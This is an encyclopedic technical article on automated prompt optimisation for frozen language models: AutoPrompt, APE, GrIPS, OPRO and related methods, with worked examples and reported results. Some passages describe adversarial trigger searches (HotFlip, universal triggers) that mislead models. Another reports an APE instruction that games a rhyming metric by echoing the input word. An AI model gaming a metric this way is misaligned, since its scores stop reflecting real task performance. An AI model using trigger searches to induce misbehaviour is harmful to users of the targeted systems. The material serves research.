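# Automated prompt optimisation for frozen language models

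## What is optimised: a prompt, a frozen model and a score

Automated prompt optimisation is a family of methods for improving the written instructions given to a language model. A language model is a program that continues text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time. Its output depends on its input text and on its weights, the billions of numbers it acquired in training. Prompt optimisers change the instructions but not the weights, so the model is called frozen. They try out different instructions on a task where someone can measure success, such as sorting emails or answering exam questions, and keep the ones that score best.

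Automated prompt optimisation changes the task prompt, the fixed text that comes before every input of a task. In *When Does Few-Shot Prompting Help?*, Dwivedi and Soni (2026) sorted news articles with the prompt "Classify the following news article into one of: World, Sports, Business, Science/Technology", plus a request for the category name alone. The model receives this instruction, then any worked examples, then the article. The instruction stays the same over thousands of calls, each with a new article, so a small improvement in its wording benefits many of them.

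### Why wording matters

A language model computes the probability of each possible next token from all the tokens before it. Two phrasings of one request are therefore two different inputs, and nothing in the arithmetic forces the outputs to agree. Liu and Chu (2026), in *Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity*, worked out how far they can diverge. If $h_0$ and $h_1$ are the model's internal vectors for two prompts with the same meaning, the log-probability of the next token can differ by at most about

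$$\lVert \nabla_h \log p(y \mid h_0) \rVert \cdot \lVert h_1 - h_0 \rVert$$

where $y$ is the token, the first factor measures how steeply its log-probability responds to a change in the vector, and the second is the distance between the two vectors. In Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model, that distance grew from almost 0 in the early layers to about 70 in the late ones. A high ceiling only permits different outputs, but Liu and Chu also forced the two vectors to coincide at a chosen layer, and the model's sensitivity to phrasing fell. Their models were all small, with four billion weights at most.

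*Prompt-agnostic Language Models* (Sadrieh, 2026) reviews earlier measurements, including a gap of up to 76 accuracy points between prompts that differed only in details such as separators, capitals and spacing. In the Llama 2 family, the spread between prompts was slightly wider at 70 billion weights than at 7 billion. Newer models have the same weakness. *GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) searched for harmful wording and found that adding trivia about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins to otherwise sound instructions cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on a 30-problem mathematics competition from 76% to 10%. Most of the failed responses ended with the literal placeholder from the formatting instruction instead of an answer, so the trivia probably disrupted the answer format and not the mathematics.

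In Sadrieh's own experiments on four models, an average of 54% of the variability on individual examples came from the interaction between the phrasing and the example. A single phrasing was rarely the best or the worst everywhere. A comparison of two prompts on a handful of inputs may therefore reflect which inputs were chosen rather than which prompt is better overall.

### The objective

Agrawal and colleagues state the optimisation problem for prompts and weights together, because they want to compare methods that change one with methods that change the other. Chen (2026), in *Simplicity Goes Far*, holds the weights fixed. For a single prompt the problem is then

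$$\pi^{*}=\arg\max_{\pi}\ \mathbb{E}_{(x,m)\sim\mathcal{T}}\big[\,\mu(\Phi(x;\pi,\theta),\,m)\,\big]\qquad\text{using at most } B \text{ rollouts}$$

The symbols have these meanings:

- $\pi$ is a candidate, one prompt under test, and $\pi^{*}$ is the best one.
- $\theta$ stands for the model's weights, which never change.
- $\mathcal{T}$ is the task distribution, the whole population of cases that the prompt will meet in use. Each case consists of an input $x$ and a record $m$ of whatever the grader needs, such as the right answer or a set of software tests.
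- $\Phi(x;\pi,\theta)$ is the output for input $x$ under prompt $\pi$.
- $\mu$ is the metric. It checks the output against $m$ and returns a score between 0 and 1.
- $\mathbb{E}$ is the expectation, here the average score over all the cases in $\mathcal{T}$, and $\arg\max$ picks out the prompt for which that average is highest.
- $B$ is the budget. A rollout is one run of the model on one input, with its scoring.

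Recent optimisers work in different ways, but *Coding Agents are Strong Prompt Optimizers* (2026) treats them all as attempts to maximise this quantity. Nobody can compute it exactly, since most of the cases in $\mathcal{T}$ lie in the future. Optimisers estimate it by the average score on a sample of labelled cases, which requires a rollout on each case for every candidate prompt. The prompt is also a string of words, so there is no gradient to follow from one wording to a slightly better one.

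### The loop: propose, score, select

Almost every method proposes candidate prompts, scores them on labelled cases, keeps one or more, and repeats this cycle until the budget runs out. Chen built the simplest version as a baseline for more elaborate ones. It gives a language model a few randomly chosen labelled examples and asks for a prompt that fits them, scores that prompt on a fixed set of cases, and keeps it if it beats the best so far.

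Methods differ mostly in what information they use to propose new prompts. According to *Explore More, Validate Less* (2026), AutoPrompt uses gradients to pick trigger tokens, APE has a model write instructions from examples, EvoPrompt evolves a population of prompts, and ProTeGi uses written criticism. GEPA, by Agrawal and colleagues, uses a full text record of each run.

The task model does the work with each candidate prompt, and the optimiser model writes the candidates. They can be the same model, as in Chen's experiments on multi-step systems. DSPy is a Python library for building programs out of language-model calls, and its tutorial *Prompt Optimizing with GEPA* uses the small GPT-5.4 nano as the task model and the larger GPT-5.4 as the optimiser. The more expensive model adds little to the cost because the loop calls it only a handful of times. Most of the budget goes on scoring.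 On one of Chen's question-answering tasks, 50 of every 51 calls were for scoring candidates and one was for writing them.

The labelled cases fall into training, validation and test sets. The optimiser uses the training cases to learn what the task looks like and where the current prompt fails, and the validation cases to choose between candidate prompts. The researcher uses the test cases only at the end, to measure the result they report. *A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a typical arrangement, with 100 to 300 cases split equally between training and validation and a separate test set for the final prompt. The DSPy documentation recommends 20% for training and 80% for validation, roughly the reverse of the custom in training neural networks. This split suits prompt search because an optimiser can rewrite a prompt after seeing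 a few failures but needs many cases to choose between two similar prompts.

### One turn of the loop

In this invented example, a public library wants to know which comments on its website need a reply. Staff have labelled 60 comments "yes" or "no" and put 10 into training, 30 into validation and 20 into the test set. The search starts from a seed prompt, "Say whether this comment needs a reply." With this prompt, the model labels 18 of the 30 validation comments correctly, a score of 0.60.

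The loop runs the seed prompt on a minibatch of four training comments, and the task model gets two wrong. It outputs "no" for "Will Mill Road ever open on a Sunday? Typical.", which needed a reply, and "yes" for "Who doesn't love a book sale!", which didn't. The optimiser model receives the seed prompt and the two errors and writes three candidate prompts. The task model then runs each candidate on the 30 validation comments.

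| Prompt | Correct of 30 | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Seed: Say whether this comment needs a reply. | 18 | 0.60 |
| A: Answer yes if the comment contains a question, otherwise no. | 20 | 0.67 |
| B: Answer yes if the writer wants information or action from the library, whatever the tone. Answer no to praise and rhetorical questions. | 25 | 0.83 |
| C: You are an expert librarian. Decide carefully whether this comment needs a reply. | 18 | 0.60 |

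Candidate B wins and becomes the starting point of the next turn. A method that keeps several candidates might also keep A. The turn used 124 rollouts, four on the minibatch and 120 on validation. If the search stopped here, the staff would run B once on the 20 test comments and might find 15 correct, a score of 0.75. A drop like this is normal, because B was the best of four on those 30 validation comments and some of its lead was luck.

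### Weights, soft prompts and worked examples

Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning share the aim of prompt optimisation but change the model's weights $\theta$ instead of the prompt. Fine-tuning continues the model's training on examples of the task. Reinforcement learning makes outputs that earned a high score more likely, and according to Agrawal and colleagues it typically needs tens of thousands of rollouts to fit a new task.

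Soft prompts leave the weights frozen, as prompt optimisation does, but they contain no words. A model first turns each token of its input into a vector, a long list of numbers. A soft prompt is a sequence of such vectors that training adjusts directly, and they need not match any real token. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Composable Soft-Prompt Distillation of RL Experts*, trained soft prompts of 256 vectors to reproduce the effect of reinforcement learning on a model, and recovered at least 90% of the gain in 22 of 23 settings.

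The vectors are hard to translate into words. In six models, 84% to 100% of them still had their starting token as the nearest word, although in five of the six the vectors had moved far away from it. On one mathematics model, the soft prompt closed 86.8% of the gap between the original model's next-token probabilities and those of its reinforcement-trained version, mainly by making the model check its intermediate results. Written instructions to check and verify closed at most 2.1%. This comparison covers one intention on one model and does not show how much of the gap a prompt found by search could close, but it suggests that some behaviour is easier to produce with trained vectors than with written instructions. A soft prompt works only with the model on which it was trained, and training it requires access to that model's internals.

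A third related search problem is choosing the worked examples, or demonstrations, that the prompt gives the model to imitate. Four examples from a pool of 50 can make 230,300 different sets, ignoring order. *Sample Efficient Demonstration Selection for In-Context Learning* (Purohit, V and colleagues, 2025) treats the choice as a bandit problem, in which each set's quality can be learned only by testing it, and concentrates the tests on the sets most likely to score well. *ClusterFewshot* (2026) groups examples by meaning before scoring them.

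More examples do not reliably help. Across the five models that Dwivedi and Soni tested on 200 news articles, the best number of examples ranged from none to eight. One example raised the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, of Llama 3.1 8B from 0.53 to 0.86, while two examples lowered that of Llama 3.3 70B from 0.91 to 0.64.

Examples and instructions can overlap. MIPROv2, a widely used optimiser, searches over both at once, and an optimiser model that sees examples may copy them into the instructions it writes. DSPy's *Optimizers* recommends favouring instructions when the labelled data are few or skewed, though only as a default, because a set of examples tends to fit the cases it came from, while a general rule carries over better to new ones.

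### Why people optimise prompts

People most often optimise the prompt instead of the weights because they cannot access the weights. Many of the strongest models are available only through a company's interface, and a prompt optimiser needs only to send and receive text. It can also start from little data. DSPy's documentation reports substantial value from 30 examples, though it recommends at least 300.

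Another reason to optimise prompts is to save money by using a smaller model. In the DSPy tutorial, whose toy task is writing haiku, optimisation raised GPT-5.4 nano's score from 78.1% to 90.1%. The larger GPT-5.4 scored 82.4%, but its prompt was not optimised, so the comparison favours the smaller model. According to DSPy, a single optimisation run can cost hundreds of dollars, and makes economic sense only if the resulting prompt serves many calls. The owner can run the search again when a new model comes out.

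The result is also ordinary text, which a person can read, correct and dispute. This is an advantage over a table of weights or a soft prompt, but reading a prompt doesn't always reveal how it will affect the model. Few readers of the sentence about honey would have guessed that it could help lower a model's score by 66 points.

### Systems with several prompts

Many applications call a language model more than once. To answer a question that needs information from two documents, a system might search with the question itself, then use separate model calls to summarise the results, write a second search query from the summary, and compose the answer. Researchers call such an application a compound system. Each model call is a module with its own prompt, and a program controls when each module runs.

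The objective hardly changes for a system with several modules. Each candidate is now a list of prompts $\Pi=\langle \pi_1,\dots,\pi_n\rangle$, one per module, instead of a single prompt $\pi$. $\Phi$ becomes the whole system, and the metric still scores only the final output. In one such system, Agrawal and colleagues started from this seed prompt for the second search: "Given the fields question, summary_1, produce the fields query." The optimised version is about a page long. Among other things, it directs the model to look for what the first search missed. For example, if the summary gives the population of one parish and the question concerns the wider region, the query should name the region.

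Lee, Yi and colleagues (2025), in *Compound AI Systems Optimization*, separate methods that improve a system's parts while keeping the connections between them fixed from methods that also redesign those connections. GEPA keeps them fixed. The search still grows quickly, since ten possible wordings for each of four prompts make 10,000 combinations. A low final score also does not show which module went wrong, and the fault may lie in a summary that dropped a name two steps before the answer. Working out which part caused a failure is called credit assignment. Lee and colleagues distinguish numerical signals from feedback in natural language, and the difference matters most here because written feedback can identify the faulty step, which a score of 0 cannot do.

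## Trigger tokens chosen by gradients

A language model turns its input tokens into vectors called embeddings, which have gradients even though words do not. A gradient shows how fast some quantity would rise or fall if each number in the vector changed slightly. AutoPrompt, one of the earliest prompt optimisers, uses these gradients to estimate which token would work best at each place in a prompt. It has no optimiser model because it calculates the candidates from the task model's own embeddings and gradients.

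### How AutoPrompt works

Shin, Razeghi and colleagues (2020) built *AutoPrompt* for masked language models such as BERT and RoBERTa, which fill in a blank in a text instead of continuing it. They therefore had to turn each task into a fill-in-the-blank exercise. To classify a film review as positive or negative, they used a template with the review first, then the trigger tokens, then a blank. The trigger tokens are the same for every review, so they serve as the task prompt.

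The word that the model puts in the blank also has to count as an answer. Each class $y$ has a small set of label words $\mathcal{V}_y$, and the probability of the class is the sum of their probabilities:

$$p(y\mid x)=\sum_{w\in\mathcal{V}_y}p(\text{blank}=w\mid x)$$

Here $x$ is the filled-in template. For RoBERTa, "marvelous" was a positive label word and "worse" a negative one. Shin and colleagues picked these words from the vocabulary using a small classifier they trained on the labelled reviews.

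The trigger positions start out empty, and the search fills and refills them by repeating these steps:

1. Run the model on a batch of labelled examples and compute the log-probability of the right answer. Then run the calculation backwards to get the gradient of that log-probability with respect to the embedding at one trigger position.
2. Use the gradient to estimate, for every token in the vocabulary, how much the log-probability would change if that token took the position.
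3. Shortlist the $k$ tokens with the highest estimates. In the sentiment experiments $k$ was 10 or 100.
4. Run the model on a second batch with each shortlisted token in place, and keep the prompt that makes the right answers most probable.
5. Check the prompt on the validation set. When the search ends, return the best prompt found at any point.

The estimate in step 2 treats the log-probability as a straight line near the current embedding. If $e_w$ is the embedding of a new token $w$, $e_j$ the embedding now at position $j$, and $g_j$ the gradient there, then

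$$\log p(y\mid x_{j\to w})-\log p(y\mid x)\;\approx\;(e_w-e_j)^{\top}g_j$$

where $x_{j\to w}$ is the template after the swap. The part $e_j^{\top}g_j$ is the same for every candidate token, so the ranking needs only the other part:

$$\mathcal{V}_{\text{cand}}=\underset{w\in\mathcal{V}}{\text{top-}k}\;\big[\,e_w^{\top}g_j\,\big]$$

Testing every token directly would take one run of the model per token, and a vocabulary has tens of thousands of tokens. Ranking them all by gradient takes about as much computation as one forward and one backward run.

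### One swap in numbers

Suppose a library classifies book reviews, and one review is "I missed my stop reading this." The template adds one trigger token, currently "the", and a blank. The correct word for the blank is "great", and the model gives it a probability of 0.30, which is a log-probability of −1.20. To keep the arithmetic short, each embedding in this invented example has two numbers (BERT's smaller version has 768), and the gradient at the trigger position is $g=(2,-1)$.

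| Token | Embedding | $e_w^{\top}g$ | Estimated change | Log-probability in a real run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| the (current) | (0.1, 0.3) | −0.1 | 0 | −1.20 |
| totally | (0.4, −0.1) | 0.9 | +1.0 | −1.25 |
| review | (0.5, 0.2) | 0.8 | +0.9 | −0.80 |
| lamp | (0.3, 0.1) | 0.5 | +0.6 | no run |
| of | (−0.2, 0.4) | −0.8 | −0.7 | no run |

With $k=2$, the shortlist is "totally" and "review". The estimate ranks "totally" first, but in the real run it makes the right answer slightly less likely. The token "review" raises the right answer's probability from 0.30 to 0.45, so it fills the position. A linear estimate is unreliable for a jump from one token to another, and the real runs can correct its mistakes only among the shortlisted tokens. They can't recover a good token that the estimate left off the shortlist, as might have happened here to "lamp".

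### HotFlip and universal triggers

The estimate comes from research on how to mislead classifiers. Ebrahimi, Rao and colleagues (2017), in *HotFlip*, wanted to find the single change of letter that would most damage a news classifier. They represented each letter as a list with one entry per letter of the alphabet, 1 for the letter present and 0 for the rest. Changing $a$ into $b$ lowers one entry by 1 and raises another by 1, so the effect on the model's error $J$ is roughly

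$$\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(b)}}-\frac{\partial J}{\partial x^{(a)}}$$

One forward and one backward pass give this difference for every possible change at once. In one example, changing the last letter of "mood" to a capital P changed a story's predicted label from "World", at 57% confidence, to "Science/Technology", at 95%.

HotFlip looks for a different change for each text. *Universal Adversarial Triggers for Attacking and Analyzing NLP* (Wallace, Feng and colleagues, 2019) searched for one short string that would work in front of any text. It applied HotFlip's estimate to whole tokens and averaged the gradient over a batch. One three-word trigger cut a sentiment classifier's accuracy on positive reviews from 86.2% to 29.1%. AutoPrompt keeps the shared string and most of the search, but looks for tokens that make the right answer more likely.

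### Results in 2020

Shin and colleagues were more interested in measuring what a model had already learned than in building useful classifiers. They tested sentiment on the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, a standard set of sentences from film reviews. For comparison, they used the handwritten prompt "this movie was" followed by the blank, with "fantastic" and "terrible" as label words.

| Method | BERT | RoBERTa |
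|---|---|---|
| Handwritten prompt | 63.2% | 85.2% |
| AutoPrompt | 82.3% | 91.4% |
| Fine-tuning | 93.5% | 96.7% |

With the weights frozen, AutoPrompt beat a handwritten prompt by 19 points on BERT and 6 on RoBERTa, though fine-tuning remained well ahead. The trigger tokens may not explain the whole gain, because the handwritten prompt had one label word per class, while AutoPrompt could use up to five. Going from one label word to three raised validation accuracy by about 5 points for BERT and 10 for RoBERTa, and the number of trigger tokens made little difference. The handwritten prompt was also a single attempt, whereas AutoPrompt's search ran for two days on eight graphics processors.

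The other main test was fact retrieval on LAMA, a benchmark that covers 41 relations, such as a person's place of birth, with up to 1,000 facts each. The model is given a name and has to fill in the missing fact. With handwritten prompts, it got 31.1% right. *How Can We Know What Language Models Know?* (Jiang, Xu and colleagues, 2019) had collected better wordings by mining and paraphrasing text, and its best single prompts reached 34.1%. AutoPrompt searched for a separate prompt for each relation, using up to 1,000 other facts of the same kind, and reached 43.3%. Shin and colleagues concluded that BERT contained more factual knowledge than earlier tests had suggested.

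*Factual Probing Is [MASK]* (Zhong, Friedman and Chen, 2021) showed that much of the gain came from patterns that the training facts shared with the test facts, although no fact appeared in both sets. A word-counting classifier trained on the same facts, without any language model, got 24.6% of the test facts right, partly by learning patterns such as Chevrolet making the Chevrolet Impala. Zhong and colleagues then split the test into facts that simple models could guess from the training data and the rest. AutoPrompt scored 68.2% on the guessable facts, against 41.5% for handwritten prompts. On the rest, about two-thirds of the test, it scored 26.7% against 24.3%.

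Some prompts simply made the model give the most common answer. Shin and colleagues had tried to prevent this by barring proper nouns and correct answers from the trigger positions, but the prompt for the relation "position held", which contained the words "explorers voting municipal" and "consecrated", still made BERT answer "bishop" for every person in the test. This may not matter to a user who only wants a high score on similar cases, but the higher score is misleading for a researcher who wants to measure what the model knows.

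### The need for the model's internals

Computing a gradient with respect to an embedding requires the embedding, the model's weights and a backward pass, none of which a text interface offers. Zhong and colleagues noted in 2021 that very large models behind such an interface would therefore still need prompts made of words, even though trained vectors scored higher. AutoPrompt produces prompts made of words, so anyone can send them to such a model, but its search can't run through the interface.

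### Unreadable strings

RoBERTa's best sentiment prompt was "atmosphere alot dialogue Clone totally". Such strings can work better than sensible wording. *Unnatural language processing* (2023) found that when OPT-1.3b, an open model with 1.3 billion weights, had to name the continent of a place, "Antarctica = sequelsStationrough" worked better than "belongs to the continent of". Antarctica is the right answer to 72% of the continent questions in LAMA, so part of the string's advantage may come from containing the most common answer.

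The strings look like this because the search rewards only the right answer. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, studied the problem by searching for a question $q$ that would make a small Llama model give a known answer $a$. They argue that the search should minimise two terms instead of one:

$$-\log P(a\mid q)\;-\;\log P(q)$$

The first term is small when the question makes the answer likely. The second is small when the question itself is likely text, and without it nothing in the search favours English. On 371 question-answer pairs, gradient-guided swapping with the first term alone made the answers more probable than the real questions did, but the prompts were gibberish. Adding the second term to the same search did not fully fix this. The most natural prompts came from a random sampling method that started from a fluent question, written by a model trained to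 write backwards from the answer. These prompts made the answers slightly less probable than the real questions did. The fluent start probably explains part of the improvement in naturalness, since Nando Tezoh and colleagues report that it greatly improves the other searches too.

Unreadable strings have some structure. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) searched for strings that would make a model behave as it does after an ordinary sentence, then removed the tokens one at a time to measure each one's effect. Usually one token had far more effect than the others, and the influential tokens were mostly nouns and punctuation. Ordinary sentences had the same pattern, but the optimised strings used words that are rarer in the training text. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) found that the last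 token is often intelligible, and that human experts can reliably pick out the influential tokens afterwards.

### Failure on other models

Prompts that a gradient search finds for one model may work poorly on another. In *Can discrete information extraction prompts generalize across language models?*, Rakotonirina, Dessì and colleagues (2023) ran AutoPrompt on 15 models with the LAMA facts, then tested prompts found for one model on others. Prompts from the smaller BERT scored 50.1% on that model and 47.0% on the larger BERT, whose own prompts scored 49.5%. They scored 37.8% on the larger RoBERTa, whose own prompts scored 44.1%, and 4.7% on GPT-2, whose own prompts scored 11.4%.

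Some trigger strings contain fragments that run together into non-words such as "slalomgraphers", which another model may split into different tokens. Token order also matters, even in strings that look random. The smaller BERT's prompts kept only 23% of their accuracy after their tokens were shuffled. Searching with two models at once raised average accuracy across the 15 models from 26.9% to 29.5% when BERT proposed the tokens and T5 chose among them. Another pairing did worse than either of its models alone.

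In the same experiments, AutoPrompt scored 12.9% and 15.4% on the two largest versions of GPT-2, below the handwritten prompts at 15.5% and 17.0%. This was a warning sign, because models like GPT-2, which continue text from left to right, later became dominant and include today's chat models.

### After strong models moved behind an interface

GPT-3, the much larger successor to GPT-2, was available only through a text interface, and the search for better prompts largely moved to methods that work through such an interface alone. These methods also keep the prompt readable, as Sharma and Henley (2026) note in *Modular Prompt Optimization*. *Automatic Prompt Optimization via Heuristic Search*, a survey by Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), classes gradient-chosen tokens as one approach among many. In most of the others, a language model writes or edits the prompt.

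Researchers still use gradient methods on open models. *EmbedGrad* (2025) adjusts the embeddings of an ordinary prompt directly. *ADAPT* (2026) describes how swapping tokens can find inputs that activate a chosen feature inside a model, which helps show what the feature represents. Similar searches can find strings that make models misbehave.

*BayesPO* (Zhou and Ou, 2026) uses gradients to refine prompts written by a language model. Zhou and Ou tested it on 24 small tasks, such as forming plurals, with six examples each, starting from instructions that APE had produced for Qwen2.5-7B, an open model. The search swaps one token at a time and includes a term that favours natural text. Average accuracy rose from 60.04% to 63.23%, but the search took about ten times as long as APE. Thirteen tasks improved, nine got worse and two stayed the same. Accuracy on one task, finding the second letter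 of a word, rose from 10% to 63%, which accounts for more than two-thirds of the average gain. On another, accuracy fell from 81% to 49% after the search added a length restriction that probably suited only the six examples.

The naturalness term made the prompts read more like English, but they did not always describe the task accurately. For the task of naming the larger of two animals, the new prompt contained the instruction to "take two numbers and find the one that is more significant". This prompt raised accuracy from 51% to 66%.

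## Instructions written and ranked by a language model

An optimiser that changes whole phrases or sentences does not need gradients, so it can work through a text interface alone. Early versions reworded prompts with tools such as translation software, and from 2022 researchers used language models to write candidate prompts.

### Paraphrases and phrase edits

Jiang and colleagues produced their paraphrases for the LAMA facts by back-translation. A translation program turned a handwritten prompt into seven German versions, then each of those into seven English ones. They kept the 40 English versions that the program rated most probable and chose the one that produced the most correct answers on the training facts. One such rewording, from "plays in" to "plays at" in a prompt about players' positions, raised accuracy by 23.2 points.

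No wording was best for every fact. The best single paraphrases produced the right answer for 34.1% of the facts, but at least one paraphrase did so for 47.9%. Part of that difference is due to chance, because 40 attempts at a question will sometimes include a lucky guess.

Prasad, Hase and colleagues (2022), in *GrIPS*, edited longer instructions that people had written for human annotators. A parser first splits the instruction into phrases. Each round then makes five candidates, and each candidate differs from the current instruction by one random edit:

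- deleting a phrase
- swapping two phrases
- replacing a phrase with a paraphrase from a small paraphrasing model
- putting back a phrase that an earlier edit deleted

The task model runs every candidate on 100 labelled examples, and the best one replaces the current instruction if it scores higher. The search ends after ten rounds, or sooner if the score stops improving, so it uses at most 5,000 rollouts per task. The score is

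$$\text{balanced accuracy}+10\,H$$

Balanced accuracy weights every class equally, however rare. $H$ is the entropy of the model's predicted labels, which is highest when the model uses all the labels equally often. This term penalises prompts that make the model always give the same answer, as AutoPrompt's "bishop" prompt did.

On eight tasks with two possible labels each, the search raised accuracy by 9.4 points for GPT-2 XL, and by 4.3 and 2.4 points for a smaller and a larger version of InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained to follow instructions. Even with this gain, GPT-2 XL reached only 58.9%, below the 59.8% it would have scored by always giving the most common label. For the smaller InstructGPT model, the gain fell from 4.3 points with 100 scoring examples to 1.0 with 20.

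Some of the edits the search chose made no sense. For sorting tweets into positive and negative, it produced the instruction "In this task, you are given a text from tweets . There." for GPT-2 XL. This scored higher than the original, even though it no longer names the two labels. Prasad and colleagues also point out that their edits can't add new information to an instruction.

### Writing instructions from examples

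A language model can write an instruction from scratch when given examples of the task. *Instruction Induction* (2022) tested this on 24 small tasks, such as finding antonyms and translating single words. The largest InstructGPT model received a few input-output pairs and wrote an instruction that could have produced them. On 12 of the 24 tasks, its instructions reached at least 75% of the accuracy of human-written ones. The older GPT-3 scored below 10% on 20 tasks. Accuracy on each task was averaged over 100 generated instructions, so these results reflect a typical instruction rather than the best one.

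Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022) added the selection step in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*. Their method, Automatic Prompt Engineer (APE), has a model write about 50 instructions, scores them all and keeps the best. APE is a generate-and-select method, meaning it chooses among candidates without revising any of them in response to feedback.

APE can get its candidates in two ways:

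- **Forward generation** uses an ordinary model that writes from left to right. The request describes a friend who received an instruction and five inputs, lists the friend's outputs, and ends with the words "The instruction was". The model's continuation is the candidate.
- **Infilling** uses a model that can fill a gap anywhere in a text. The request can then begin "I instructed my friend to", followed by a gap, with the input-output pairs after it. This suits texts in which the instruction comes first, as it normally does.

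In both cases, random sampling lets the model write different instructions from the same examples. The examples keep the candidates close to the task, a large advantage over GrIPS's random edits.

### Scoring and filtering the candidates

Zhou and colleagues tried two scores. Execution accuracy, which they took over from *Instruction Induction*, is 1 if the model's output matches the right answer $a$ and 0 otherwise:

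$$f_{\text{exec}}(\pi)=\mathbb{1}\big[\Phi(x;\pi,\theta)=a\big]$$

The alternative is the log-probability that the model gives to the right answer after reading the instruction and the input:

$$f_{\log}(\pi)=\log p(a\mid \pi,x)$$

APE scores each candidate instruction by execution accuracy or log-probability, averaged over the training cases. Log-probability gives more detail because it can separate a near miss from a complete failure. Zhou and colleagues expected this to help when all the candidates were poor. Across the 24 tasks, however, execution accuracy agreed better with test accuracy, so they made it the default.

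Running every candidate instruction on every training case takes many model calls, so APE filters the candidates in stages. It first scores them all on a small random subset of the training cases and drops the weak ones. It then scores the rest on a fresh subset, updates their average scores and drops more. When only a few are left, it scores them on the whole training set.

### One round with invented prompts

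Suppose a library's catalogue moves an article at the start of a title to the end, so "The Moonstone" becomes "Moonstone, The" and "A Room with a View" becomes "Room with a View, A". "Bleak House" stays as it is. Staff have 60 correctly converted titles for training. The optimiser model sees five of them and writes six instructions. The filter scores all six on 10 titles, the best three on another 20, and the best two of those on the last 30.

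| Candidate | First 10 | Next 20 | Last 30 | All 60 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: Move the first word to the end, after a comma. | 5 | | | |
| B: If the title begins with "The", move that word to the end, after a comma. | 9 | 14 | 24 | 47 |
| C: If the title begins with "A", "An" or "The", move that word to the end, after a comma. Otherwise copy the title. | 8 | 19 | 28 | 55 |
| D: Write the title as a library catalogue would list it. | 7 | 15 | | |
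| E: Put the words of the title in alphabetical order. | 2 | | | |
| F: Copy the title. | 5 | | | |

Candidate C wins with a score of 55 out of 60 (0.92). The filter used 180 rollouts instead of the 360 needed to score every candidate on every title.

Each candidate is a guess about the rule behind the examples, and the wrong guesses fail in different ways. B led after the first ten titles because only one of those titles began with "A" or "An". A stricter filter that kept only the leader would have dropped C, so the first subset must not be too small or the first cut too severe.

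The example also shows how the two scores differ. Suppose the model gets "An Ideal Husband" wrong under both B and C, but gives the right answer a probability of 0.02 under B and 0.40 under C. Execution accuracy is 0 in both cases, while log-probability correctly ranks C higher, at −0.92 against −3.91 for B.

If the optimiser then resampled around the winner, it would ask the model for a variation on C with the same meaning. The model might write "Put a leading article last, after a comma, and leave other titles alone." This is the same rule, so it would probably score about the same.

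### What APE achieved in 2022

With InstructGPT as both optimiser model and task model, APE's instructions matched or beat human-written ones on all 24 instruction-induction tasks. The interquartile mean, which averages the middle half of the scores, was 0.810 for APE and 0.749 for the human prompts. APE also beat the same generation method without selection on every task.

One of the 24 wins came from exploiting the metric. For the rhyming task, APE chose an instruction to return the input word with its first letter capitalised. Every word rhymes with itself, so this scored 100%, while a plain request for a rhyming word scored 55%. When Zhou and colleagues added examples of real rhymes after the chosen instruction, its accuracy fell to 3%.

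The second test used 21 tasks from BIG-Bench, a large collection of language-model tests. APE's instructions beat the benchmark's human-written prompts on 13 tasks and matched them on 4. On a scale where 0 is random guessing and 100 is an expert human, the average score rose from 16 to 22. One task, counting objects, rose from 2 to 44 and accounts for a third of the improvement. Even with APE's instructions, most of the tasks remained hard for the model.

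The ranking of instructions depends heavily on the scoring metric. Zhou and colleagues selected instructions for truthfulness alone on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to elicit common falsehoods. The top instructions told the model which questions it could decline to answer. With one of them, 95% of the answers were true but only 22% were informative.

APE also looked for a better version of "Let's think step by step", a phrase that gets a model to write out its reasoning before answering. It found "Let's work this out in a step by step way to be sure we ...", which raised InstructGPT's accuracy from 40.7% to 43.0% on GSM8K, a benchmark of school mathematics problems.

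Zhou and colleagues also found that accuracy rose as they went from 4 candidate instructions to 128, but with diminishing returns, and about 64 were enough to match the human prompts. Larger models wrote better instructions on average, though small models still wrote a few good ones that selection could find. The large models were often cheaper overall despite their higher price per token, because scoring made up most of the cost and their shorter instructions cost less to run.

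### Little gain from repeated search

The iterative version of APE uses a model to reword the best instructions while keeping their meaning, then scores and filters again. The average quality of the candidates rose over about three rounds, but the best instruction tended to stay the same. In a comparison on six tasks, iterating helped slightly where APE had trailed the human prompts and made little difference elsewhere. Zhou and colleagues left iteration out of the default method. Chen's simple 2026 baseline is also a form of generate-and-select.

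A later experiment on a stronger model also suggests that rewording alone has limited value. Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, started from short default prompts for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and had the model rephrase them without changing the meaning. They found no significant gain on any of three sets of problems (science questions, logic puzzles and arithmetic), whether or not they tested the new prompts on validation data. Asking the model to improve the prompts, still without showing it any results, did help on the science questions and the arithmetic. When asked to improve a prompt, the model can also add advice, such as to reason in steps.

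### OPRO: past prompts with their scores

Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models as Optimizers*, gave the repeated search a memory. Their method, OPRO (Optimization by PROmpting), shows the optimiser model the best prompts found so far with their scores, and asks for one that will do better. The request, which they call the meta-prompt, has these parts:

1. Up to 20 earlier prompts in order of score, lowest first, each with its training accuracy as a whole number.
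2. Three examples from the training set, with a marker showing where the prompt will go.
3. A request for a new text that differs from the old ones and scores as high as possible.

At each step, the optimiser model answers this request eight times. The task model runs the eight new prompts on the training cases, and any prompt that ranks among the best 20 enters the next meta-prompt. Yang and colleagues ran up to 200 steps. For GSM8K they scored prompts on 3.5% of the training problems, about 260, so each step took about 2,100 rollouts and a full run took over 400,000. The optimiser model receives the scores, but not which problems the task model got wrong with each prompt or why.

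"Large Language Models as Optimizers" first tested whether a model can use scores to improve its guesses. The model was given earlier guesses at the slope and intercept of a hidden straight line, along with their errors, and asked for a better pair. GPT-4 needed 17 to 26 different guesses on average when the answer lay in the range of the starting guesses, and about 100 or more when it lay far outside.

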